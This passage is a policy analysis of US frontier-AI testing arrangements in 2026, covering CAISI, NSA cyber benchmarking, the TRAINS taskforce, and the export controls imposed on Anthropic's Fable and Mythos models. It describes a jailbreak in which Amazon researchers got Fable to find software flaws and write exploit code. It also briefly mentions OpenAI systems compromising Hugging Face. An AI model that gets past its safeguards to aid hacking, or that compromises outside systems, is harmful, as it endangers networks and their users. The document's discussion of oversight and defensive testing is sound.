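- By the same date, the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. These could include joint red-teaming exercises.

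These tasks mostly address different dangers from those in section 3.3 of NSM-25. The standard methods are for checking that AI the government relies on is secure and works as intended. The partnerships are meant to stop theft and "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the output of a better one. A joint exercise could also explore whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but Trump did not ask for that. However, he ordered a classified annex by September 3, which could contain such instructions.

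NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency such as NNSA could therefore seek to keep testing a company's model for dangers after the government had stopped buying it.

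In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz disagree about how much changed. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden sent the testing of frontier models through NIST and that Trump brought it in-house. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change.

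Horowitz and Nguyen are each partly right. Horowitz is writing mainly about the military's own use of AI, where both presidents wanted human commanders to remain accountable. Nguyen is right that the national-security agencies gained influence, but they already did much of the testing under Biden, who had assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA and all nuclear-related testing to the Energy Department. CAISI's voluntary tests also continued after June.

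### Where this left the taskforce

NSPM-11 did not abolish the taskforce when it rescinded NSM-25 and "associated guidance." That phrase is vague, but a group of agencies is not guidance, and AISI had set up the taskforce without a specific order from Biden. NIST last updated its page about the taskforce a month before the rescission and kept the statement that the group put NSM-25 into practice.

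The loss matters most when CAISI, which chairs the taskforce, needs help from another agency. Before June, it could cite a presidential memorandum when it asked the NSA for an expert or the Energy Department for a test result. Afterward it had the AI Action Plan, which only makes recommendations, and its own list of duties, which in November still included coordinating evaluations with other agencies, according to NIST. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, but not to Commerce, which houses CAISI, or to Health and Human Services, which houses the National Institutes of Health.

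The executive order probably hurt the taskforce's role in cyber testing more than the rescission did. The NSA and CISA, both founding members of the taskforce, now have a presidential order to work together, with Treasury, on a process that CAISI does not run. They may still find the taskforce useful for borrowing experts such as biologists or comparing methods, but they do not need it to coordinate the government's most urgent tests.

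| | 2024: NSM-25 | 2026: Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Cyber, nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy | The order covers only cyber; NSPM-11 covers AI that national-security agencies use |
| Lead | AISI for unclassified tests except nuclear; NSA for classified cyber tests; Energy for nuclear and radiological tests; shared for classified chemical and biological tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA for cyber, with NIST consulted; mainly NSA, Defense and intelligence officials for the tasks in NSPM-11 |
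| Secrecy | Classified and unclassified tests | Classified benchmarking; no mention of unclassified tests of companies' models |
| Who decides | Each agency judged its own results; no official set a common threshold | The NSA director sets the cyber threshold and probably applies it |
| Who informs the developer | AISI, as the main point of contact | Treasury, NSA and CISA share assessments "as appropriate"; no single contact |
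| Who reports to whom | Agencies to AISI within 30 days; AISI and Energy to the president every year | No reporting rule for test results; NSA and intelligence officials send test methods to the science adviser and the national cyber director |

Under both arrangements, the company decides whether to release its model, unless the government uses some other law to stop it.

Trump's order covers only cyber. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, however dangerous it was. This is strange because, according to the Wall Street Journal, worry about biological weapons was part of the background to the administration's actions that month. CAISI still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among its subjects, and the Energy Department still has the staff and legal authority to handle nuclear secrets. But after June,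 no public presidential order directed anyone to test companies' models for nuclear, chemical or biological dangers. The taskforce may have become more useful in these fields, since no other body has a public assignment to coordinate them.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, some of whom said that administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but did not confirm or deny the pause.

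The administration does not appear to have explained its reasons. It may have been concerned that public scores could help reveal a secret threshold. If CAISI published a model's cyber results and the NSA's treatment of that model later became known, outsiders could start to work out where the threshold was. This would be a reason to withhold cyber scores for the most capable models, but a poor reason to withhold reports on biology or general methods.

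On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, a letter opposing the pause. Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the two agencies work together, without taking the new work away from the NSA, whose expertise he called "world-class". The Office of Senator Ted Budd published the letter on June 30 in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

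The order makes Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for sharing assessments with developers and researchers. The only decision it gives to the NSA director alone is the determination about covered models. Budd also overstated the director's power by writing that the order let the director decide when to share assessments. The difference could matter if CISA wanted to warn a developer and the NSA preferred not to.

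CAISI was publishing again by July 17, 38 days after the Journal's story, when it released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026). It judged that the Chinese model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, and found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

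Either the pause had ended by then or it had never applied to Chinese models. CAISI's publishing record does not show which. Eleven weeks passed between its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but it had previously gone about five months without publishing an evaluation, when nobody had reported a halt. CAISI does not appear to have published a full evaluation of an American model since the pause, but it had not published one in the year and a half before the pause either.

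### The case for the NSA

The NSA knows things about hacking that no civilian tester does. If a model reports a flaw in a widely used router, CAISI might need days to find out whether the flaw is real and exploitable, while the NSA might immediately recognize it as one that a foreign intelligence service is already using. The NSA can also compare a model's hacking skills with those of its own operators, which is a much better guide to the danger from a hostile state than the model's performance on contest puzzles.

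CAISI was also too small to do all the testing itself. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, and reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. The safety documentation that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not mention, but the published record gives little reason to rely on it alone to test the most dangerous models.

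CAISI's limited independence is another weakness. Commerce exists largely to promote American business, and Transformer notes that this purpose could conflict with CAISI's safety work. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense department.

The other two leads add less technical strength. Treasury knows the banking system but lacks the expertise to run a government-wide response to AI risks, in the Brennan Center's view. CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported that by October CISA was missing from the new White House task force on AI. The leading officials also disagreed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent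 thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Given these weaknesses and disagreements, the NSA may have had to do most of the technical work, whatever the order intended.

### The case for CAISI

Companies also have reason to be wary of the NSA's skill, because the agency uses the same skill to break into foreign networks as to defend American ones. If a model finds a flaw in a product that foreign governments use, the NSA has a motive to keep the flaw secret, while the developer and its customers would want it fixed.

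Foreign developers have even more reason to hesitate. Ropes & Gray warns that sending a model to an American signals-intelligence agency for secret evaluation could raise national-security concerns in the developer's home country. A French company, for example, might be willing to work with a standards institute but not with the NSA. Testing under the order could then leave out some of the models the U.S. government knows least about.

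CAISI had already earned some trust through its agreements with five American developers. According to Transformer, CAISI's staff are widely considered some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, so it can notice when a new model improves in several fields at once, which a cyber benchmark would mostly miss.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that safety benchmarks should be public and easy to interpret because AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI according to the article's biographical note, now runs an AI company. Open benchmarks let outsiders find mistakes and let small developers test their own models. Publishing the methods and broad results while keeping the questions secret would preserve much of this benefit without spoiling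 the tests.

Administration officials defend involving several agencies by saying that AI touches many industries, the news site KQ2 reported in August. That is reasonable as long as each agency has a clear job. Biden's split between classified and unclassified cyber tests gave each agency one, and Trump could have kept that split and added the threshold. His order still permits a similar arrangement, because the three leading agencies can ask CAISI to help and can use its agreements to reach developers, but CAISI would take part only if asked.

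### One official, two roles

In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, objected instead that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's proposal, argued that this makes the system less credible because nobody with the relevant technical expertise is in a position to catch errors.

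Errors are likely even if everyone at the NSA is careful and honest. On a hypothetical benchmark of 50 independent hacking tasks with a threshold of 25 successes, a model that can solve 45 percent of such tasks on average should fall below the threshold, but it would reach it by chance about 29 percent of the time. A model that can solve 55 percent would wrongly fall below the threshold about 20 percent of the time. The NSA could reduce these errors with more tasks or repeated runs, but an outsider could not tell whether it had done so.

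Faults in the test itself, such as the cheating CAISI found in its own test records, are harder to fix by repeating the test. A secret benchmark could have the same problem, and fewer people would be able to notice it.

The federation's remedy is to add an assessor from outside the agencies that make the decision. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are private or university-run organizations that do long-term work for the government. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services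 for government use, works similarly.

The federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts and the staff to do the work. The delay is a more serious problem than the expense, which may be minor. If an assessor took ten days to check a result, and the check came out of the 30-day access period, the government would lose a third of its time with the model. It would be better for the assessor to check the benchmark and the threshold in advance, then review individual decisions only when a result was close or a developer disputed it.

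A second drawback is that these centers are independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which pays for much of their work and contains the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important client that its test was badly designed. CAISI does not depend on the NSA for money, so it could be a more independent reviewer if it had enough cleared staff. Reviewing a benchmark would take far fewer people than running one.

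The federation would instead have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The order contains no such criteria, although early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a bank or a security company. Clear rules would make favoritism easier to spot without revealing anything about the secret benchmark.

The final framework may already deal with some of these objections. The White House finished it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later declined to hand over key documents about it.

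## Testing and release decisions from June to December 2026

The government forced Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model ten days after Executive Order 14409 was issued, before the order's benchmarking process existed. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. On June 12, the Commerce Department put both versions under export controls, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

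### The warning about Fable 5

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff red-teamed Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not name the US agency. It was most likely CAISI, which had an agreement to test the company's models, and CAISI may have brought in experts from other agencies through the taskforce, but both points are guesses. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials about the release several times and that they had not objected.

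The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the threat to banks. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

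Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national-security threat without explaining it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model. The government treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

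### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no more help than products already on the market.

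Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, gave it some outside support. She read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of question that network defenders would normally ask.

Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the report instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. The concern has some basis, because a filter that lets through one forbidden but harmless request might also let through a harmful one. A government test could have settled whether Fable's filter let through harmful requests, but no agency appears to have published such a test.

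The two sides also had no common scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

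By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score high on the fourth, because it amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix any flaws. Users of the scale would still have to decide how much weight to give a technique that is easy but unlocks little.

### Foreign access to Mythos

The government had another reason besides the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

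According to the same Post report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with controls a couple of weeks earlier, over the foreign company's access. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat.

This dispute weakens the idea that better testing would have prevented the order. A red team can test whether strangers can get past a model's filters, but not whether an authorized customer will pass the model's answers to Beijing.

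### Which agencies took part

CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, but Transformer described the center as "only peripherally involved" in the decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate part of the department, handles export controls. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that Commerce teams led the technical talks about the jailbreak. The NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part. Axios did not mention CISA.

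CAISI contributed most clearly by testing Fable's safeguards, both the original ones and an improved version that Anthropic built during the shutdown. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but CAISI does not appear to have published its assessment. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's testers thought highly even of the safeguards that Lutnick's department had just treated as inadequate. Either the testers reached this view after June 12, or their view did not determine the department's decision.

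The improved version includes a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A persistent user could still occasionally get past it, though Anthropic says the resulting answers may lack the detail an attacker needs. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, it let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. In the part of his announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would reach the wrong users), but did not cite a test by CAISI. The public got Fable back on July 1, after 19 days.

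The government had more access after the dispute than before it. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

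Anthropic listed the offices it had dealt with over the previous ten weeks, including CAISI, but neither Anthropic nor the main news reports mentioned the taskforce. This is weak evidence that the taskforce was not involved, since a news story would probably identify an NSA expert who joined a call through the taskforce only as someone from the NSA. Still, the known discussions were between named agencies, company executives and Cabinet secretaries, who did not need the taskforce to reach one another.

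### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launching it. At the government's request, the company limited the June 26 release to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

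It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But RANE, a risk-analysis firm, described them as vetted by the government, and PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote that the administration had approved them.

On July 8, 12 days into the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. During those 12 days, the administration does not appear to have said which agency tested the model, what the testers found or what changed before July 8. It may have asked for the delay to give defenders time to use GPT-5.6 before attackers could, which would not have required a bad test result.

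Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to both this decision and the action against Anthropic. The known outside testers of GPT-5.6 include SecureBio and the UK institute, neither of which is part of the US government. CAISI could have tested the model confidentially, but the officials it advised would not have been bound to follow its advice.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these episodes created a licensing system. He makes the argument most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center. No single step amounted to licensing, he writes, but together the steps let the president set the standards for a new model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. The June order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing, but OpenAI accepted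 a "voluntary" request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the system covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

People with quite different politics reached a similar conclusion. Before the end of June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order was really an involuntary system of preapproval. An unnamed person told Axios that companies would not "screw with the White House" after this.

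An administration official's explanation to Axios partly supports Conner's view. The official said other companies' models were not national-security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, the official said, so that the government could first make sure its own defenses were strong enough. As models improve, a rule like this would soon cover every new frontier model. It is also stricter than the order, which only invites developers to take part.

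Supporters of the administration think the government was doing its job. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* defends the export controls as a way to keep powerful hacking tools from China and Russia, and notes that Commerce lifted them once it saw progress on safeguards and on preventing diversion. David Sacks, by then an informal adviser to the White House, wrote during the shutdown that the administration valued Anthropic's abilities and that the problem should be easy to resolve. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, criticized the action because Anthropic had already complied with voluntary review, but acknowledged that voluntary systems may need some coercive power behind them.

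Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main worry is that an administration already in court with Anthropic over a military contract could use its discretion to delay one company's model and let a rival's through, and nobody outside could tell whether the reason was a test result or a grudge. A normal licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that the system was "almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance, according to PYMNTS.

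A court might also strike down the controls. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for models people use over the internet. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied instead of challenging the letter in court, so the government could still threaten another company with the same controls.

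"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June. It is less clear that the term fits the rest of the year, because both decisions came before the government had finished the framework the order called for.

### The August framework

In early August, a White House official said that the framework was complete and had met its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials then met AI companies at the White House. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration did not plan to publish it.

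The press has reported a few of the framework's terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies may submit closed models, whose files they do not publish, for government review under security terms agreed with the company. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a consultant at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The framework therefore does not affect CAISI's evaluations of open Chinese models.

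The public still does not know the threshold for a covered model, which models have crossed it, or who the trusted partners are. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that the government may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but warns that a process built on White House discretion could become permanent without outside advice. Secrecy also makes it hard for a small developer that was not at the meeting to prepare for a review whose terms it has not seen. Officials later refused to hand over key documents, so the public knew little more in November than in August.

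The companies taking part included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The table compares them with the companies in CAISI's agreements and in the accord that followed in September.

| Company | Known testing agreement with CAISI, May 2026 | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
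| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, later SpaceXAI | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

The White House had brought in Meta and Nvidia, which had no known agreement with CAISI. This is the best argument for running the process from the White House, since CAISI, a small office in NIST, had not brought in either company in almost two years. But the companies' participation is not evidence that the new arrangement tests models better, or that it tests Meta's and Nvidia's models at all.

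### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, according to *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen. Nguyen thinks many people overlooked a concession by Trump, who encouraged the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards themselves. Only weeks earlier, Trump had talked of watching the industry closely through the Justice Department.

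Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, that weekend. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

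This White House task force adopted a charter in October. Unlike the TRAINS Taskforce, it consists of some of the most senior people in the government and deals with policy. Nguyen calls it the government's unified effort to put the accord into practice. He expects it to issue voluntary guidance, study how adversaries misuse AI and consider whether the government needs new enforcement powers. Nothing made public gives it the authority to block a model or provides it with laboratories for testing.

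Its relation to CAISI is also unclear. To find out how dangerous a model is, the force could ask CAISI, the NSA or a national laboratory, and Clayton's own office supervises the intelligence agencies. The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House would bring CAISI's expertise closer to the force, but they were to report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, not to Clayton. The TRAINS Taskforce could also help, since it already brings together experts from more than ten agencies, but there is no public sign that Clayton has called on it.

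Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on November 2 that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the task force, even though the task force promised to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. The task force has said it will consult such operators, so it will need either CISA's existing contacts or new ones of its own.

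CISA kept its formal duties under Executive Order 14409, under which it shares responsibility for cyber benchmarking with the NSA and the Treasury. It could therefore be helping to decide which models are dangerous while having no say in the body that sets policy on them. The Treasury has far less expertise in hacking but takes part in both the benchmarking and the policy body.

### Auditors by December 31

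On December 3, the White House set dates for carrying out the accord, Reuters reported. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors should expect the companies to meet.

An audit of this kind mostly covers different things from a government test. An auditor might check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, limited access to its unreleased models and told its board about bad results. A company could pass that audit and still release a model that helped someone build a weapon, because a private auditor would not normally have the secret knowledge needed to recognize the danger.

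So the audits add to government testing but cannot replace the classified part. They could help the testers, for instance by confirming that a company sent CAISI the same model it later released. The accord's "independent safety evaluations" are more like the work CAISI already does. If private firms do these evaluations, the White House might decide it needs fewer unclassified tests from CAISI, though it has not announced such a plan. Unlike CAISI, a private evaluator would depend on fees from the company it evaluates.

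### Nguyen's proposals for the force

Nguyen expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization, through which an industry writes rules for its own members. As chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw one such organization, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers.

Nguyen thinks nobody will trust six companies to define safety, choose the measurements and judge themselves. He writes that, left alone, they would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, how controllable it is, and how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry. National-security agencies would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights. He therefore proposes a "national security bridge", through which an institution such as Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute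 would help decide what the organization measures. Civil society groups would nominate an organization to represent concerns about harms such as those to children.

His second proposal is to widen the membership to include government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and health-care companies that use frontier models. If the organization rejected their advice, these members could object publicly or appeal to an official chosen by Clayton's force. The UK institute and other allied bodies would have a separate forum. Nguyen also wants the force and the companies to agree on how to report serious incidents, such as those in which OpenAI's systems compromised the technology company Hugging Face and other institutions.

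The bridge would do some of what NIST set up the TRAINS Taskforce to do. Sandia has been a member of the taskforce from the start, and deciding what to measure is close to the taskforce's stated job of developing new benchmarks. CAISI could save time by offering the taskforce as the bridge, but a single laboratory with a contract and a budget might work better than a group whose members can decline to help.

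Nguyen partly recognizes a weakness in the comparison with finance. Brokers generally have to join the financial regulator to do business with the public, and a federal agency with legal powers supports it. An AI developer could leave a voluntary organization whenever it disliked a decision. Nguyen leaves the force to assess whether a law or an executive order should back up the companies' rules.

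### Proposals for Congress

The bills that would write CAISI into law concern who tests models. After June, several people also asked Congress to decide who may stop a release, and on what evidence. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified, but that Congress should pass a law setting clear rules for testing and approving such models. Anthropic took a similar position on the night it shut down Fable, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts".

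In the most detailed version, Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that it discloses its reasons, that the company can go to court and perhaps that Congress can overrule the decision. He cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of the problem. Court review would affect testing as well as release decisions, because the government would have to defend its evidence before a judge. A CAISI report that the company could read would be much easier to defend than an NSA score withheld from the company.

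OpenAI's call for a stronger CAISI is part of a wider plan summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the plan, CAISI would become the government's main evaluator of frontier models and measure how far AI is improving itself. The plan would also turn several state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law and then override the states.

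The America First Policy Institute, though it supports the administration, sees a gap in the new rules. The order's early-access period covers only models due for release, but companies use their best models internally first. In early 2026, those models were about two months ahead of anything the public knew about. A spy could steal such a model, or an employee could misuse it, before the government learned it existed. The order also allows assessments during development, but it is unclear whether these would give the government access to such a model.

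The institute offers three remedies. The agencies could interpret the existing voluntary framework to include internal models, the president could require companies to submit them, or companies could report regularly on their best internal models to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and others. Regular reporting would be the mildest option, and it would give CAISI and the NSA the same information at the same time. The reports would also be valuable to thieves because they would list weaknesses in the models and in the computer systems that run them.
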